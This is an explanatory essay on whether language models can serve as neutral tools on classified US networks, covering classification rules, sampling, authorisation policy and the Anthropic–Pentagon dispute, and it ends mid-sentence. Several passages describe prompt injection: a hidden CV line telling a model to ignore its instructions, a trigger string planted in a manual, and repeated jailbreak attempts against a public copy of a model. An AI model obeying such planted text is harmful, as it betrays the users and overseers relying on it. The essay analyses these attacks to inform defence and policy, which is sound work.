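# Can AI models be treated as neutral tools in classified and national security work?

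## What "neutral tool" means and how secret information is protected

Large language models are programs that write text and software code in reply to ordinary written requests. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude are the best-known examples. According to *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024), the US Defense Department created a task force in August 2023 to find low-risk uses for them, and at that stage the work was mostly summaries, wargames and paperwork. Some of it now happens on networks that hold state secrets, and people disagree about whether the models are neutral tools. Some regard a model as a neutral tool like any other software and hold its user responsible for the results. Others argue that a model cannot be neutral because it composes replies by probabilistic inference, and so may generate, transform or expose sensitive information that its user never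 meant it to touch.

### The two positions

The critics' best argument starts from how governments mark secrets. A writer on a Canisius University blog makes it with two imaginary animals, the Omigar and the Drevil. The writer described each animal in a separate document, gave both documents to ChatGPT, and asked questions that required combining them. One reply was that Omigars might not take kindly to Drevils because Drevils bark, which was in neither document. The documents could instead be reports of troop movements, readings from a sensor in the same area on the same dates, and the sensor's technical manual. A model that connects them can produce a fact no person has yet noticed, so no official has decided how secret that fact is.

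To be sure of the markings, the Pentagon would have to inspect every possible answer to every possible question. The Canisius writer rejects two ways around this. Human review would fail because there are too few reviewers. A second model with access to Top Secret material could check the answers of a model on a Secret network, but flagging an answer as Top Secret would confirm that the Secret network now holds Top Secret information, and staff would have to take the machine offline and clean it.

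Others reach a similar conclusion by looking at reliability. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, wrote in *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) that the most advanced models "remain probabilistic and brittle", especially against an adversary, and that their developers have no mature way to test them for high-stakes national security work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that a model has no inherent way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. David C concluded that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that cannot tolerate the risk left over after every precaution.

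The opposite view also has official backing. Lai and Spring published *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2023. They wrote that "AI is a type of software system" and that the ordinary disciplines of secure software apply to it. They granted that some weaknesses are peculiar to AI, but said an attacker can often change a model's output by breaking into the conventional software around it, so engineers should fix that software first. In May 2026 ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and five allied agencies recommended that organisations fit the risks of AI agents (models that can take actions with tools, such as reading files or sending messages) into their existing security model. One of the five was David C's own employer, so agencies do not divide neatly between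 the two views.

The Pentagon's version of the argument is about how the tool is used, and it leaves responsibility with the people who give the orders. In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the department held that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department's chief technology officer saw no need for further limits on domestic surveillance because law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

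A defender of this side can also compare models with human analysts, who draw inferences, misremember where they read something and reveal too much in conversation. Governments vet analysts, limit what they can read, keep records and punish breaches, but they don't require proof that an analyst will never combine information from two documents. A model on an isolated system, with every request and reply logged, might be easier to supervise than an analyst.

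Machine inference is not a new worry either. *Inference and Cover Stories*, a US government paper on secure databases, discusses cover stories, which are false but plausible entries that hide a true one from readers who lack clearance. Nearly every cover story contains some fact, and the designer must make sure that this fact does not reveal the secret, even indirectly. A technical report from the US National Computer Security Center lists remedies from the same period: careful labelling, altered replies to risky queries, and audit trails. The Canisius writer accepts this history but replies that the older inference systems ran on a finite list of rules that people had written and could check, whereas nobody wrote the rules inside a language model. The question is therefore whether confinement and logging, which were good enough for systems whose inferences people could enumerate, are good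 enough for a language model, whose inferences nobody can enumerate.

### Three senses of neutrality

"Neutral" has too many meanings in this debate. *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, 2025) cites the historian Melvin Kranzberg's dictum that technology is never neutral, and concludes that its good or bad effects depend on the people who use it. Critics of the neutral-tool view make the first claim, and defenders make the second. It helps to separate three properties that a system can have or lack.

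A system is *neutral as to intent* if it does what its user asked and nothing more. A photocopier that copies the page it was set to copy is neutral in this sense, but it would not be if it also emailed the page to the accounts department.

A tool is *neutral as to information* if its output reveals only what the reader is entitled to know and is no more sensitive than its marking indicates. The search box on a shared family computer often fails this test. For example, someone types "eng" and the box suggests "engagement rings", which their partner looked up the night before.

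A tool is *neutral as to values* if it brings no preferences of its own, or of its maker, to the task. A map that lists petrol stations according to how much they pay its publisher is not neutral in this sense, even if the map is accurate.

The search box did what its user wanted and wasn't biased for or against marriage, but it still spoiled the surprise. Language models can also fail in one of these respects and not the others. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them, and the model does so. The system has stopped doing what the recruiter asked, even though it has leaked no secret and isn't acting on a corporate preference.

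Values can even conflict with intent. An opinion piece in Defense One (2026) contrasts Grok, whose answers shifted towards the political beliefs of its founder, Elon Musk, with Claude, which is among the most successful models at avoiding political positions. Claude does this largely by declining to answer, which Stanford researchers call approximating neutrality by refusal, but a user who wanted an answer may not consider that neutral. This matters for intelligence analysts because US intelligence rules already require them to be objective and independent of political considerations. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a call for research from an Air Force intelligence staff, leaves open how to verify that a model's summaries meet those rules.

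The Canisius argument is only about information, so someone could accept all of it and still think that models follow instructions well and have no political bias.

### How a language model produces an answer

What a model writes depends on its *weights* and its *context window*. The weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. A large model has many billions of them, and they stay fixed while it is in use. The context window is the text available to the model when it answers: standing instructions, the user's request and any documents supplied. From the weights and this text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. Picking the token is called *sampling*, and it usually involves chance.

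Suppose a port clerk asks why a naval ship is late. The context window holds a public notice that mentions maintenance and an internal note about a fault in the sonar. The model has got as far as "The ship is late because of", and the probabilities for the next word (made up for this example) are:

- "maintenance": 0.60
- "sonar": 0.30
- "weather": 0.10

The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.60 selects "maintenance", one from 0.60 up to 0.90 selects "sonar", and the rest select "weather". One clerk's draw is 0.42, so the clerk reads that the ship is late because of maintenance, which was already in a public notice. A second clerk sends the same request, with the same weights and documents, but the draw is 0.71. This clerk reads that the ship is late because of sonar repairs, which discloses a defect in a warship. A third clerk might get "weather", which is false.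 If ten clerks ask, the chance that at least one of them reads about the sonar is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

Operators can make the output less random by lowering a setting called temperature. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 0.5, the figures above become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As *T* approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so every clerk gets "maintenance".

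Making the model always choose the likeliest word protects secrets less than it seems to. If a clerk instead asks which piece of equipment the ship is waiting for, "sonar" may well be the likeliest word, and the model will then disclose it every time. The Canisius writer concedes that an operator could fix one reply to each question but points out that the number of possible questions is still infinite. Training a model to refuse certain requests also makes leaks less likely but doesn't rule them out. The Mack Institute at Wharton, a business school, notes that such constraints are an imperfect guard because the underlying process is probabilistic.

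So the critics probably put too much emphasis on the word "probabilistic". Random sampling makes the system harder to test, but an operator can switch most of it off. Whatever the settings, the answer still depends on everything in the context window at once, through weights that nobody can read as a set of rules.

### Where the sensitive information sits

A model can leak only secrets it can access. Those secrets could be in any of three places, which require different precautions.

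Information enters a model's weights through training, including *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on new data. It is not stored as a file that someone could find and delete. The Mack Institute warns that a model trained on classified text may base its responses on that text even when it doesn't quote it. Lai and Spring, who argue that AI is ordinary software, accept that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, and say that a cautious policy would restrict access to the model as tightly as access to the data. A commercial model newly installed on a secret network, with its weights unchanged, does not raise this problem because it has not been trained on the network's secrets.

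In everyday use, most of the risk comes from the context window. Anything a user pastes into it can affect any later part of the reply, as the sonar note did. The model no longer has the text after the session ends, but the text may remain in a saved conversation or in the logs that security staff keep.

*Retrieval* means fetching documents from a store and placing them in the context window, which leaves the weights unchanged. It lets a model summarise files written yesterday, and an Air University paper predicts that analysts will come to depend on it. It also gives security staff something familiar to control, because a document store can check each user's permissions before it releases anything. The check has to happen before the fetch, because once a document is in the context window, only the model's own behaviour keeps it from the reader. David C advises relying on safeguards outside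 the model, and passes on a rule of thumb that a model handling text from some party should have only that party's privileges.

### How classification works

Governments' systems for protecting secrets long predate AI models and assume that people do the reading and writing. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, defines three levels of classification by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A large body of "controlled unclassified information", such as personnel records and some technical data, falls below these levels. It is not legally secret, but it is not for the public either.

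To read classified material, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a reason connected with their work, which officials call *need to know*. An analyst of North Korean missiles may hold a Top Secret clearance but have no work-related need to read a file on a source in Moscow. Especially sensitive material goes into separate compartments or "special access programs" with their own lists of approved readers.

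*Original classification* is the first decision that information needs protection, and only officials with formal authority can make it. Nearly everyone else does *derivative classification*, which means carrying existing markings into a new document that restates or summarises classified material. An officer who summarises a Secret report in two lines of an email must mark those lines Secret, unless they leave out whatever made the report Secret. Somebody has to judge whether they do, including each time a model writes the summary.

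Under a rule called *compilation*, items that are harmless singly may be classified when brought together, so the markings on the sources do not settle the marking of the result. The executive order applies this rule when the combination reveals a further association or relationship that itself merits classification and that the separate items do not show. For example, a base's fuel deliveries, its leave calendar and a notice of road closures might each be public, but together they could reveal the date of a deployment. The Defense Department's 2023 task force was already looking into how language models affect this rule. Language models are good at making such connections. Just Security describes research in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to their owners' LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some of the people in a set of anonymized interviews.

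Compilation also makes neutrality about information a demanding standard. Computer scientists have a strict version, called noninterference, which requires that what an uncleared observer sees not depend on the secret at all. A system can violate this requirement without quoting a classified sentence.

A *spillage* occurs when classified information reaches a system or person not approved for it. Usually, someone has pasted a Secret paragraph into an unclassified email. Staff then have to trace every machine and mailbox the paragraph reached, isolate them and clean them, whether or not the spillage was intentional. The same rule applies to the second model in the Canisius example, which checks answers from above.

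The main physical defence is the *enclave*, a closed computing environment approved for information up to a stated classification level. Before a system runs there, an official must grant it an authorisation to operate, which formally accepts the risk that remains after assessors have examined its controls. Some enclaves have an *air gap*, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. By 2024 the CIA had adopted a Microsoft model that runs in an air-gapped cloud, so nothing CIA analysts type can reach Microsoft over the internet.

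Air gaps and similar barriers protect very well against outsiders. They also keep the maker of a commercial chatbot from seeing users' questions, which is a common fear. They do much less to enforce need to know among insiders, who all hold clearances but are not all entitled to the same files. If the model can retrieve files from every compartment, an air gap won't stop it from revealing a source in Moscow to a cleared user who isn't entitled to that information.

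### Where the models run now

The US military's main deployment is GenAI.mil, a web portal for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini approved for controlled unclassified information, according to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. ("War Department" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, whose legal name has not changed.) ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT release followed months of security testing. All three models are approved at Impact Level 5, the highest level for unclassified data on the department's scale for cloud services.

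Use of GenAI.mil has grown fast, though the reported figures conflict. On September 22, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total for the portal's whole life. One of the officials may have had an old count. Accounts of agents also conflict. The department claimed in May that personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of them, but in September an official with access told Vincent that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to their inbox. Users had generated tens of millions of prompts by May, so even a fault that occurs once in a hundred thousand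 answers would occur hundreds of times.

The central document for secret work is the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, announced on May 1, 2026. It lists eight companies that are to deploy their AI on the department's classified networks "for lawful operational use", at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Level 6 covers information up to Secret and Level 7 covers highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

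Claude was already on these networks, under a pilot programme, before the agreements. By September 10 the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other companies' models, and it expected to finish that month. Users of Maven, the military's Palantir-built data system, had switched to ChatGPT and Grok months earlier. On September 22, Mazol described plans to go further, putting frontier models first on SIPR, the department's Secret network, then on JWICS, its Top Secret network, and then inside special access programs.

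How people use the models on those networks is mostly not public. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, July 2026) complained that the department was not telling Congress or the public how it uses these tools.

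## The US rules that govern AI models in national security systems

An official must sign an approval before a program can run on a secret US network. Such a network is a *national security system*, a US government information system used for intelligence, military or classified work, and it has its own security rules. Officials have always signed on evidence that a program's protections are good enough, without proof that it is free of faults. People who regard a language model as a neutral tool, like ordinary software, rely on these rules and think the same kind of evidence is enough for a model.

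### How ordinary software gets approved

Federal law and Pentagon policy require organisations to assess and authorise IT systems before using them operationally, according to CD&I's *Cybersecurity Guidelines for Project Development*, a guide from a Pentagon office that works on special operations projects. Suppose an Army depot wants to put a database of spare parts on the Secret network. Its staff would go through roughly these steps:

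1. They categorise the system by asking how much harm would follow if outsiders read its data, if someone altered the data, or if the system went down. A list of tanks waiting for engines would tell an enemy which units can't fight, so the depot rates confidentiality as high. A day without the database would be a nuisance, so it rates availability as low.
2. They select controls, which are specific safeguards such as smart-card login or encrypted disks. Most come from a catalogue of more than a thousand entries that NIST, the US standards agency, maintains.
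3. Once the controls are in place, assessors who did not build the system test them. They try to log in without a card, scan for known flaws and check that the logs record what they should. Their report lists whatever failed.
4. A senior official reads the report and decides whether the system is worth the risk that remains. If it is, the official signs an authorisation to operate, often with conditions and an expiry date.
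5. Staff monitor the system for as long as it runs. They read the logs, install patches and repeat the tests after any major change, and the official can withdraw the authorisation.

The signature makes a named person responsible for the remaining risk, and nobody has to prove first that the database has no bugs. Officials authorise operating systems with tens of millions of lines of code, even though the makers publish fixes every month for flaws that earlier tests missed.

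The Pentagon has been revising this procedure. Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the department announced a five-phase replacement for its old framework, which it faulted for relying too much on "static checklists". The CD&I guide uses the department's newer name but still directs projects to the old framework, so both frameworks seem to be in use. Both require someone to assess the system and someone to accept the risk.

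On June 12, 2026, President Trump reorganised the bodies that write the rules for national security systems. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) issues directives that bind every agency with such a system. Its four members represent the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office (OMB) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's director can also issue emergency directives when a serious threat appears. NIST's standards apply as a minimum where the committee has not written its own.

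NSPM-12 mentions AI only in a cross-reference about computing facilities. So unless the committee writes specific rules for AI, a language model on a secret network has to meet the same minimum standards as a depot's database.

### What carries over to a model

If the depot adds a language model so that a clerk can type "which tanks are waiting for engines?" instead of filling in a search form, most of the safeguards still work. The clerk logs in with the same smart card. The model runs inside the enclave, with no connection to its maker. The database can withhold any record the clerk isn't allowed to read, whatever the model requests. The system logs every question and answer. Engineers still patch the operating system, and the depot's commander is still responsible for what the depot does.

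Official guidance mostly assumes that AI can be governed like other software. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the existing risk process to AI instead of setting up a separate one. On its AI website, the department refers AI projects to the same general authorisation instructions as other software projects. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees how agencies handle classified information, forbids staff to enter such information into an AI system connected to the internet or to anything else outside approved environments, a restriction that would also make sense for a spreadsheet.

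Choosing the controls is harder. The Pentagon's chief information security officer, David McKeown, told Federal News Network in 2024 that his team had written a set of AI controls covering training data, inputs, outputs and models. He called the set a start, and described it as "a little bit more vague" about what to look for than comparable sets for other technologies, which give detailed instructions.

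Fixing errors in a model also differs from fixing them in a database. If the database shows a clerk the wrong record, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line of code, but nobody can trace a model's wrong answer to such a line. Engineers can reword the model's standing instructions, filter its output or train it further, though further training may spoil answers that used to be right. They would have to re-test far more after changing a model than after changing one line of the database's code.

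A more basic problem with ISOO's notice is that it could lead a security officer to conclude that freezing a model makes its answers predictable. The notice distinguishes "open" AI systems, which adapt as people use them, from "closed" ones, which change only when a developer or administrator changes them. It lists pre-trained models without updates as closed, and says a common feature of closed systems is that the output "can largely be known in advance". That is true of a rule-based program, but the port clerks who got three different explanations for one late ship were all using a model with the same fixed weights.

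The notice also has an intermediate type, open to incoming information but closed to outgoing information, which fits a model with retrieval better. But the test for this type is whether a user's information leaves the session or the system, so it doesn't help the depot decide which of its own cleared staff should see an answer.

### What NSPM-11 requires

On June 5, 2026, a week before NSPM-12, Trump signed the main public order on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and its "associated guidance", which appears to include the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). That framework required AI to perform well enough for government staff to trust it.

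Commentators disagree about whether the new memo favors speed or caution. Small Wars Journal (2026) described a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the administration becoming more careful. The text supports both readings, because it directs agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and also to test them rigorously.

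The central demand is that all AI the agencies adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines the four qualities as follows:

- Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
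- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary.

None of these has a numerical threshold. A strict reading of "without failure" would exclude every language model and most other software, so in practice an agency has to decide how much failure it will accept. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, offers a practical reading in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Under this reading, staff should secure and test the system before they rely on it, then monitor it in use and be able to cut it off "the moment it goes wrong". The case for treating models as neutral tools is most persuasive here, because an operator can disconnect a model without understanding its weights.

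The four qualities concern neutrality as to intent more than secrecy. For example, a model could reliably answer every question, including those it should have refused. The memo addresses secrecy separately by requiring that testing assure "appropriate confidentiality", but it does not define what is appropriate. Another rule covers neutrality as to values by barring agencies from using or developing AI to "embed ideological bias". Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for all these duties, which is consistent with the neutral-tool view.

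#### The clause on suppliers

Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The clause followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude.

The punctuation of the original seems to make the approval apply only to modification. On that reading, a supplier could not keep an off switch even with the government's consent. The White House's fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, is looser because it would also allow disabling and degrading with prior approval.

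For a database, the clause is close to ordinary change control, in which the supplier sends an update and the customer decides whether to install it. The clause leaves a gap for AI models because the supplier has already shaped their behaviour in training. If a model has been trained to refuse certain requests, it isn't clear whether the supplier has "prevented use" of it. An air gap stops the supplier from changing the model later but doesn't remove preferences already in the weights.

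The words "or adversary" make the clause even harder to satisfy. Someone who can insert misleading instructions into a document that a model reads may be able to degrade its answers, so probably no current model strictly complies. Most conventional software wouldn't either, because it contains undiscovered flaws.

Suppliers still have reason to take the policy seriously, because the White House tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with it. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memo's main policies to become contract requirements.

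#### Spillage

The White House recognises in NSPM-11 that an AI system can spill secrets by accident. The memorandum mentions spillage once, in its definition of "AI incident response". That term covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance, data loss or spillage in AI systems, whether caused by an attack or a malfunction, and whether intentional or not.

The memo defines "AI incident response", but its public text never uses the phrase again, so it gives no agency a duty under that term. The classified annex may do so. The public duty to report comes from NSPM-12, under which the NSA's director was to recommend new reporting standards for incidents on all national security systems, including thresholds for which incidents agencies must report. Depending on those thresholds, one over-classified sentence in the answer the depot's model gives a clerk may be too small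 to report, even if it happens every day.

### Which of the required policies have appeared

Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to produce the main rules under NSPM-11, and 120 days, until October 3, for the more technical work. The documents that matter most for models on secret networks are these:

| Document | Who must produce it | Due | Public status in early December 2026 |
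|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | CNSS and OMB | September 3 | Apparently unpublished |
| Update of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | Secretary of War | September 3 | Apparently unpublished |
| Classified annex to NSPM-11 | Not stated | September 3 | Secret, so the public can't tell |
| Joint strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | Intelligence director, Secretary of War and NSA director | October 3 | Presidential advisers review it before publication |
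| Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and intelligence director | October 3 | Presidential advisers review them; publication only "where appropriate" |

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had last updated the weapons directive in January 2023. That version still seems to be current. Officials may have finished some of the other documents and kept them secret.

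The missing CNSS policy matters more for this question than the weapons directive. It was to set out how agencies govern AI on national security systems, include reporting requirements, and resemble the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. The committee may have been too busy to issue it, because Trump asked for it while the committee was also revising its existing policies. NSPM-12 gave the committee 90 days to review every policy it had ever issued and another 90 to rescind or harmonise the ones that needed it, a schedule that runs to about December 9.

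In the meantime, the earlier AI framework is gone, with no public replacement. Models on secret networks must still go through the ordinary authorisation process, and agencies have their own policies. But the public government-wide rules treat a model like other software, largely by default. They don't reflect a considered finding that models need nothing more, since NSPM-11 itself orders something more.

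### Whether steerability concedes the critics' point

The White House defines steerability in terms of shaping a system's behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour comes from something other than a specification. A spreadsheet doesn't need to be steerable, because a programmer specifies what it does, and if it does something else, the programmer has made a mistake. The memo also directs agencies to prioritise research on making AI more reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which would be less urgent if existing methods were already good enough.

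A defender of the tool view could answer that the word means little more than "configurable". Engineers tune an autopilot's internal behaviour to hold a course, and a radar operator adjusts how readily the set reports a faint echo. Both devices are tools, even though they need special tests that a spreadsheet doesn't. Aircraft engines and explosives also have their own safety rules, and nobody concludes from those rules that they have intentions.

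The defender is right that special rules don't make something less of a tool, but these rules support part of the critics' case. Engineers can specify an autopilot's course and measure how far it strays. An instruction such as "Answer the clerk's questions helpfully, but reveal nothing the clerk shouldn't know" is much harder to specify, and training gives a model only a tendency to comply. By asking for steerability, the White House accepts that a model's compliance is a matter of degree and that agencies have to check it. Guidance that NSA (2026) published with other agencies in October is more explicit. It includes a category of incident in which AI agents take significant actions "outside of the user's intent".

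The definition also leaves out whose objectives count. Nguyen takes them to be the commander's. The wording would equally fit a model that its maker had steered towards the maker's own objectives, though other parts of the memo are clearly meant to prevent that.

### The objection from safety engineering

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to how officials and companies decide that a model is safe enough. Their argument begins with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis, recommended that the risk from nuclear power stay below about 100 deaths a year per million people. A figure like this is a *risk threshold*, the level above which someone has to act and below which society may accept the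 risk.

Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and leave it to others to decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over that decision. They say these groups have used a supposed arms race against China to justify replacing established safety methods with looser ones that keep the old names, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming". Khlaaf and West want defence systems built on general-purpose models to meet the established thresholds, with no exception for AI.

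They agree with the people they are criticising that models should meet the same standards as other defence systems, but they expect many models to fail. The argument that a model should be treated like other software therefore helps the neutral-tool side less than it seems to. If the depot's model controlled a crane, it would have to meet the standards for cranes, and being probabilistic would not excuse an accident that injured someone.

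The usual reply is that complex software and human staff are not fully predictable either, so officials who accept those risks need a reason to refuse a model that fails no more often.

Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard for AI systems because these systems fail in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from the ways people do. At the depot, a second clerk may notice a forged message that fooled the first, but a message that fools the model will probably fool every copy of it on every network, since they all have the same weights. A central fix would also reach every copy, but the damage could come first.

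Khlaaf and West want someone with public authority to decide, before the system goes into use, how much failure is tolerable. The reply that people also make mistakes refutes a demand for perfect predictability, but Khlaaf and West don't make that demand, and someone would still have to decide how much failure to accept.

Their argument applies less neatly to secrecy than to physical safety, where Starr could count deaths. The ordinary authorisation process has never included a figure for tolerable leaks per million database queries, so a defender could fairly say that the objection would apply to ordinary databases too. But a database that follows its permission rules treats the same record the same way every time, and officials can check the rules. With a model, they rely far more on watching what it does, so how much failure they will tolerate matters a great deal.

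### What a clean test can show

Suppose testers send the depot's model 3,000 requests and find nothing improper in any of the answers. It could still fail quite often. Let *p* be the chance of a failure on one request, and assume that the requests are independent. The chance of 3,000 clean answers in a row is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. To get a 95% upper bound, the testers look for the failure rate at which so lucky a run would happen only 5% of the time:

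(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

They can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 0.1% of requests. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer.) If each of GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users made only two requests a day, the system would handle a million requests, and a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day.

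The true number may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 clean trials can't rule out 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need about 3 million clean trials, and to lower it to one a year, they would need about 1.1 billion.

The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they miss half of the improper disclosures, the bound doubles to 0.2%. They will probably miss some, because an answer that combines several harmless facts into a sensitive one can look innocent. Nguyen wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the value of a standard depends on how well it can be verified.

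Monitoring can do better than testing here, which supports the neutral-tool position. About 21 full-time reviewers could read 10,000 randomly chosen answers a day from the logs, at a minute each. If they found no failures in 30 days, those 300,000 answers would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.001%, or about ten failures a day. An official could start with a small group of users and add more as the evidence builds up.

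This works only while the model stays the same. A new model has new weights, so the count starts again from zero, as it did when the Pentagon moved from Claude to other companies' models in 2026. In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to speed up the adoption of new models from several suppliers so that government staff don't fall behind the public. There are good reasons for that, including less dependence on any one company, but it means officials will often authorise a model with a short record.

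#### When an adversary chooses the requests

All these bounds are averages over the kinds of request that the testers or reviewers happened to see, but an adversary has no reason to send a typical request. Suppose the model fails whenever a certain odd string of words appears, which happens in one request in ten million. Three thousand random trials would have a 0.03% chance of including the string. At a million requests a day, the model would fail about once every ten days in ordinary use, but an adversary who knew the string could make it fail every time.

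This adversary doesn't need an account on the Secret network, because a supplier could put the string in a parts manual that the depot later loads into its records, much as the job applicant hid an instruction in a CV.

The adversary wouldn't have to know the string in advance, either. If each new trick has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, someone who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. These are the same numbers the testers used. A program could make 3,000 attempts in an afternoon, perhaps against a public version of the same model, where the depot's logs wouldn't record them. A trick that worked there might fail on the government's version, but the adversary could fail many times and keep trying.

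Conventional software has hidden triggers too, and random testing is bad at finding them, so security engineers also read the code and trace what different inputs make it do. They can do this for the programs around a model but have no comparable way to read its weights. They can and should hire people to attack the model, but if the attackers find nothing, how much that shows depends on how skilled they were and how long they tried, and it doesn't give a failure rate.

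Confinement is a better defence because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. If the database withholds every record the clerk isn't allowed to read, no prompt can make the model quote one, unless the information was already in its weights. But the database doesn't control what the permitted records reveal in combination. The clerk might be allowed to see each engine delivery and each repair order, and the model could still use them to work out the date on which a tank battalion will be ready to leave. Every permission check would have worked correctly, and a reviewer who didn't already know the date was secret would probably mark the answer as clean.

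## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department

For most of 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who decides what Claude may do on military networks. Officials objected that Anthropic had views about how the military should use its model and might build those views into it, so the dispute tests whether a model can be neutral in its values. Claude's security was not the original problem. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the department recorded no concern about the company as a supplier until March 2, 2026.

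### What the government wanted from a model

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate their answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately put partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

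That exception makes the standard easier to meet than "neutral tool" suggests. The map that lists petrol stations by how much they pay its publisher would probably meet it if the publisher printed the payments on the back. The order also treats neutrality as something a developer has to produce by training and instructing the model in a particular way, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model is neutral until somebody tampers with it.

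The order left the rules for classified networks largely unresolved, because Trump told the White House budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. He did not bar agencies from embedding ideological bias in the AI they use for national security until NSPM-11, in June 2026.

Secretary Pete Hegseth made more specific demands in an AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026. In a section on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He also ruled out models whose ideological tuning interferes with truthful answers and called for benchmarks of "objectivity" to guide purchasing.

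A supplier could meet either demand without meeting the other. The lawful-use clause governs what the supplier lets its customer do, while the objectivity demand concerns how the model answers. For example, a company could sign the clause and then deliver a model that refuses half of an intelligence analyst's requests.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked the company to drop every restriction on its use. Anthropic's policy for military customers was already looser than its commercial one, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons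 select and attack targets without a person deciding.

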